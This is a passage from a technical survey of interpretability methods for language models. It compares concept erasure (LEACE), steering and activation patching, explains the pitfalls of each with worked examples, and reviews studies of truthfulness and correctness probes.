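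| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing this information did not hurt the model's performance, so the model apparently did not use it at this point. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removal hurt performance, though six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general.

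The random control is essential here because the damage increases steadily with the number of directions removed. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 directions leaves only 30. The first row is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, while the second is much stronger.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to remove much less. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average hidden state. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change. For two classes, it computes:

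h′ = h − (c · (h − μ)) δ, with c = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ)

Here δ is the mean difference, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. In the example, which has equal numbers of each kind of review, δ is (1, 0), μ is (0.5, 0) and c is (1, −1). LEACE thus measures the verdict with the probe's noise-cancelling weights but removes it along the mean difference. Both reviews end up at (0.9, 0.4), which erases the verdict without changing the noise.

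The proof covers linear classifiers judged by a convex loss, such as the loss normally used to train probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have a high AUROC when the averages are equal. Suppose favourable reviews always score 0, while unfavourable ones score −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%. Both groups average 0, but a favourable review outscores an unfavourable one 90% of the time. Non-linear traces can also remain, and the model's later layers may be able to use them.

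When Belrose and colleagues repeated the test for parts of speech on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and the older method removed 360. LEACE did the most damage in layer 11, while the older method did the most in layer 6. The layer that seems to matter most can therefore depend on the removal method.

They also applied LEACE to every layer in turn, so that later layers could not restore the property. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. Pythia 6.9B's error rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by their frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to match that baseline, so the removal probably disrupted other computations too.

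If removing a property has no effect, the model may still use that property elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from single layers and then trained new probes on the layers above. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, the new probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The later layers could have recovered the information from non-linear traces or from BERT's special tokens, which the researchers had left unchanged.

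### Steering and patching at one layer and token

Removal tests whether the model needs a property, while steering and patching test whether changing it changes the output. For the restaurant reviews, a researcher could add the mean difference between favourable and unfavourable reviews to the hidden state at "was" after layer 16, then check whether "delicious" becomes more likely. A result at one layer or token may not hold at another.

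A successful steering experiment shows that a change at that place can produce the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces it that way. If real reviews score between −2 and 2 along the direction and steering pushes the score to 10, the later layers receive a state that no review would produce. This made the strongest steering in the emotion study described earlier hard to interpret.

Patching inserts a hidden state from a real run, although the combination of that state with the other tokens' states may be new. Mehrafarin and Konstas rotate the hidden state instead of adding to it. Rotation keeps the state's length constant, so the length can't be abnormal, but the new direction can still be unusual.

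Random directions are again a useful comparison. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, this turned an additional 44% of uncertain errors into admissions of not knowing, but only 5% of confident ones. A random direction with the same effect on unrelated text did this for 7% of the uncertain errors. With stronger steering, random directions also affected uncertain answers much more than confident ones. A researcher who tested only the "unknown" direction could easily mistake the general fragility of uncertain answers for an effect specific to that direction.

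A steering experiment can also fail for several reasons. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly, but adding its direction where the model predicts the answer had no effect at small doses. One version of the model never gave the true answer in 1,000 trials at any dose. Its preference for the false answer may have been too strong for a small push to reverse. Another version gave the true answer about 20% of the time, and its rate stayed between 21.4% and 22.6% over an eightfold range of doses. The second null result is more informative because the rate had room to move in either direction, but it still covers only small doses at one position.

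### Waking a route the model does not normally use

Replacing an entire hidden state doesn't show which part of it matters. Researchers can instead patch along one direction v of length 1, changing only the score along it:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can mislead. In its example, a network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

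Suppose the network receives 1, and the researcher patches in the score from a run on 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the first run and (5, 0, 5) for the second. Patching adds (2, 2, 0) to the first set, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the difference in the first value, which can't affect the output, to change the second value, which can. This makes the direction look as if it carries x, even though it excludes the third value.

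Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Their prompts introduce Mary and John, say that John gave something away, and stop just before the recipient's name, "Mary". They trained a direction inside one feed-forward step so that patching along it would favour "John" over "Mary". This patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Patching the entire vector at the same place increased the preference by 8%, which suggests that the model didn't rely on that step to choose the name. When they removed the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

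A direction in the hidden state passed a comparable check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues argue that hidden states are less prone to this problem.

Researchers disagree about whether such results should be called illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition also rejects intuitive and desirable explanations. The example with three values partly supports them because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its coordinates makes the misleading direction the one that carries x. Makelov and colleagues have a stronger case in GPT-2, where the feed-forward step is a separate component and replacing its whole output gives an independent check.

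### Why the end of the prompt is a special case

The model computes the probabilities for the first reply token directly from the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token. Steering near the top of the network along a direction that separates "delicious" from "disappointing" is therefore almost guaranteed to change the relative probability of those words as the first reply token. This effect is little evidence that the verdict shapes the rest of the reply.

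Later reply tokens can attend to "was", but also directly to the review. If a researcher removes the verdict from the hidden state at "was" after layer 16, attention in layer 17 can copy it back from "cold". When the model predicts the second reply token, it can again get the verdict from "cold" without using "was". If the reply stays the same, the verdict at "was" may have been a copy that the model made little use of. In Liang and Pan's arithmetic experiment, for example, the intermediate value was readable at later positions where patching never restored the answer.

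To detect such redundancy, the researcher could remove the verdict at "was" only, at the review's tokens only, and at both, each time in all layers from 16 up. If the reply changes only when both copies are removed, either copy alone was enough to produce the original reply. In that case, removing only the copy at "was" would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't use the verdict.

Mehrafarin and Konstas showed that a single change at the last prompt token can affect far more than the first word of the reply. Using an answer-only prompt, they rotated that token's hidden state once, near the top of the network, toward a direction computed for each question. They computed this direction from the hidden states of the written reasoning, favouring those they had labelled "recovering". LLaMA 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its reasoning. On one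 set of arithmetic problems, its replies grew to an average of 55 tokens and included intermediate steps.

This is strong evidence that the position can influence a whole reply, but weaker evidence that the model had already solved the problems. The researchers used the correct answers to select the states, and with nearly 200 states per question, some would lead to the right answer by luck if the question was yes-or-no. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

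The rotation could have worked in two ways. It may have changed the first reply token, for instance from a number to the start of a calculation, and the rest of the reply could then have followed from the text. Or later tokens may have attended to the altered states at the end of the prompt. Forcing the same first reply token with and without the rotation would distinguish the two, because any remaining difference would have to come from attention to those altered states.

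### Directions that decode well and steer poorly

If steering along a probe's weights fails, the model may still use the property, because probe weights also serve to cancel noise. Sadeghi and Becker studied this with a series of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ δ

Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and δ is the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example with noise of variance 1, w(λ) is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). Its direction is close to that of the best probe, (1, −1), when λ is small and approaches that of the mean difference, (1, 0), as λ grows.

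Researchers read the hidden states at the last token of each text, 44% of the way through the layers of three models, and tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment. A direction could appear to have a stronger steering effect simply because it disturbed the model more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But in all six combinations of model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them did 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. The in-between direction lost this advantage in two of the three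 models when the texts for probing and steering matched. The finding that steering works best closer to the mean difference is therefore more reliable than the exact position of the best direction.

A different approach is to split a probe's direction into parts. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a truth probe at the last prompt token. They split the probe's direction using a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

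Removing features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The output was still always "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from the model losing its ability to answer.

The comparison favours the shared features, however, because the researchers had selected them for their estimated influence on the answer. Most features are inactive in any given text, so removing random ones changes almost nothing. The ranking by alignment with the probe also ignored how active features were. When Tiwari and colleagues selected probe features partly by activity, removing 16 of them flipped 17.6% of the answers instead of 6.1%. Much of the apparent gap between what the probe decodes and what the model uses may therefore come from features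 that were hardly active. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, so the features seem to affect a preference for "True" rather than the model's honesty.

Attempts to correct a model's mistakes by steering it along a probe's direction have had little success. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness in the looped model described earlier, and none consistently improved its answers, though the tests were small. Liu (2026) ran a larger test on medical questions in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, looking at cases where Llama 3.1 8B usually found the right answer but sometimes reasoned to a wrong one. A probe distinguished these errors from others with an AUROC of 0.67. None of 29 steering configurations improved accuracy on 1,273 questions, although the same code could steer refusals.

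Removing the direction lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ten removals of random directions left it almost unchanged. Liu concludes that the signal overlaps with computations the model needs to answer at all. This would explain why removing the direction lowers accuracy but adding it doesn't raise it, since a computation can depend on a direction even if adding a fixed amount of it doesn't produce the right answer. Another possible explanation is that much of what the probe detected may have arisen only as the model wrote its mistake. The probe read the last token of the finished reply, and at the end of the prompt the probe's accuracy was only 54.4%, against 50% for guessing.
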